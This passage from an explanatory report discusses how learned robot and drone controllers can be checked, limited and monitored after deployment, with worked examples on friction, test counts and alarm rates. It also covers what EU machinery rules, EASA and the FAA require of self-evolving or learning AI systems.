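A monitor's verification can remain valid after both kinds of change if it doesn't depend on how the controller works, but it still depends on assumptions about the machine. A robot that locks its wheels at speed $v$ slides about $v^2/(2\mu g)$ before it stops, where $\mu$ is here the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. At 1 metre per second, that is 10 centimetres on a floor with $\mu=0.5$ and 51 centimetres on an oily one with $\mu=0.1$. A monitor that locks the wheels 20 centimetres from an obstacle would therefore prevent a collision on the drier floor but not on the oily one,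 even with the same controller and monitor.

### Freezing, re-checking, limiting and detecting

The simplest approach after deployment is to freeze the weights, which keeps the controller identical to the one that engineers checked. The machine can still change, however. OpenAI's block-turning policy, for example, did much worse after engineers modified the hand. A frozen controller therefore needs regular tests on the actual machine and a new check whenever the hardware changes noticeably.

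Re-verifying a controller after every update is feasible when updates are infrequent. Verifying Corsi and colleagues' small networks took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes in the simulated tasks. If a hundred robots each retrained daily, they would produce 36,500 controllers a year, and verifying them at 55 minutes each would require about four computers running continuously. But verification is much too slow for a quadrotor that retrains its policy within seconds, as in *Learning on the Fly*.

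If checks are more frequent, each one must also be stricter. To keep the total risk of a lucky pass at 1% over 365 daily updates, each check would need 1,046 runs without a failure instead of 459. The increase is small because the number of runs grows only logarithmically as the allowed risk per check shrinks.

The simulator is a bigger obstacle to verifying a retrained controller. Engineers often retrain a robot because it no longer behaves like the simulated one, for instance after a motor has weakened. If they then check the new weights in the old simulator, they might reject a good update or accept a bad one. They first have to correct the simulator using data from the damaged robot.

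Another option is to limit what an update can change and check the whole permitted range in advance. Neural-Fly's stability guarantee works roughly this way, since only twelve coefficients can change. Engineers could check the range statistically by testing the controller with randomly drawn coefficients, winds and starting states, then program it to keep the coefficients within the tested range. Sampling may still miss a small part of that range where the controller fails, and the adaptation rule could settle on coefficients in that part.

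As well as limiting individual values in a controller, engineers have to check each permitted value in every condition where it could occur. The X-15's gains stayed within fixed limits, but the maximum gain that suited thin air was dangerous in dense air.

Another program can monitor for unfamiliar inputs and raise an alarm, but reducing false alarms makes it slower to detect real changes. Suppose the alarm for the robot on the oily floor goes off when the robot slips on at least 18 steps in a block of 20. On the slick training floor, where the robot slips on half of all steps, this happens in about one of every 5,000 blocks. At 100 steps a minute, that means a false alarm roughly every 17 hours. On the oily floor, where the robot slips on 90% of steps, the alarm goes off within the first block 68% of the time, after at least 18 slips. If engineers set the alarm to go off only when the robot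 slips on all 20 steps, false alarms fall to about one in a million blocks, but the chance of detecting the oily floor in the first block falls to 12%.

A robot can detect an unseen situation only if its sensors register something unusual. The robot that stops at a forklift with a blue lamp may receive entirely familiar images, and a glass door that the sensors measure as 3 metres of open space looks like an ordinary empty room. The robot also needs a safe response to an alarm, such as stopping or switching to a simpler controller.

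The aviation study *CoDANN II* treats such detection as one part of a safety assessment, alongside uncertainty estimates and the required reliability of the network. It was written by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft. Its example is a system that detects other air traffic visually.

### What regulators accept

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will govern the safety of new machinery, including many robots, from 20 January 2027. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on the latest amendment confirms the date. The regulation excludes most aircraft and road vehicles, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

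According to a European Parliament summary, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before they go on sale. The category covers only parts that perform a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the machine. A learned walking controller might therefore fall outside it if a separate, fixed monitor performs all the safety functions.

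The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that the term covers trained models even if they stop learning before deployment, because their behaviour came from training and is hard to predict. Under that reading, a manufacturer that froze the weights would still need the outside assessment. Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad reading, and regulators may settle on a narrower one.

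The regulation allows machines to learn during use but forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes that the machine makes during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Manufacturers must consider in advance the hazards that its intended evolution could foreseeably create. In practice, these requirements favour limiting what an update can change.

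It also requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to be able to log data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. The log of safety software versions uploaded after the sale must remain available for five years. If a hundred robots each retrained their safety software daily, their logs could list more than 180,000 versions over that time.

Under the regulation, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for certain new protective measures. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to describe future updates in the original risk assessment.

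In July 2026, the European Union exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will have to follow the regulation's general rules on self-evolving machines about a year and a half before the deadline for these more detailed requirements.

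AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act. EASA's brief announcement of the proposal doesn't mention whether a system may keep learning in operation.

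The proposal doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which was used to train most of the controllers described so far. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also drafted separate technical guidance that covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present.

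The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA first released the roadmap in August 2024, according to an FAA presentation (2024).

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, though engineers still need new methods to show that a system meets them. Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a program back to a written requirement, but they cannot do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The FAA's roadmap suggests extensive stress testing instead. Operators may collect data in service and use it for retraining, but every new version has to go through safety assurance again.

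If an AI system keeps learning after deployment, nobody can approve each version separately, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process. The FAA regards this as a research topic and warns that a system could learn something inaccurate and become less safe. It suggests that such systems may need new regulations, such as rules for active monitoring or repeated certification.

A controller like RAPTOR has features of both learned AI and learning AI. Its fixed weights suggest learned AI, because engineers can test the exact network that will be deployed. But RAPTOR also adapts in flight, and a footnote in the roadmap describes learning AI as an algorithm that adapts in the operational environment. Conventional navigation software also carries estimates from one moment to the next, so memory alone should not rule out approval. An applicant would probably have to show that the controller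 stays safe over histories as long as those in real flights. The FAA recommends gaining experience first with small drones and experimental aircraft, and RAPTOR already flies small drones.
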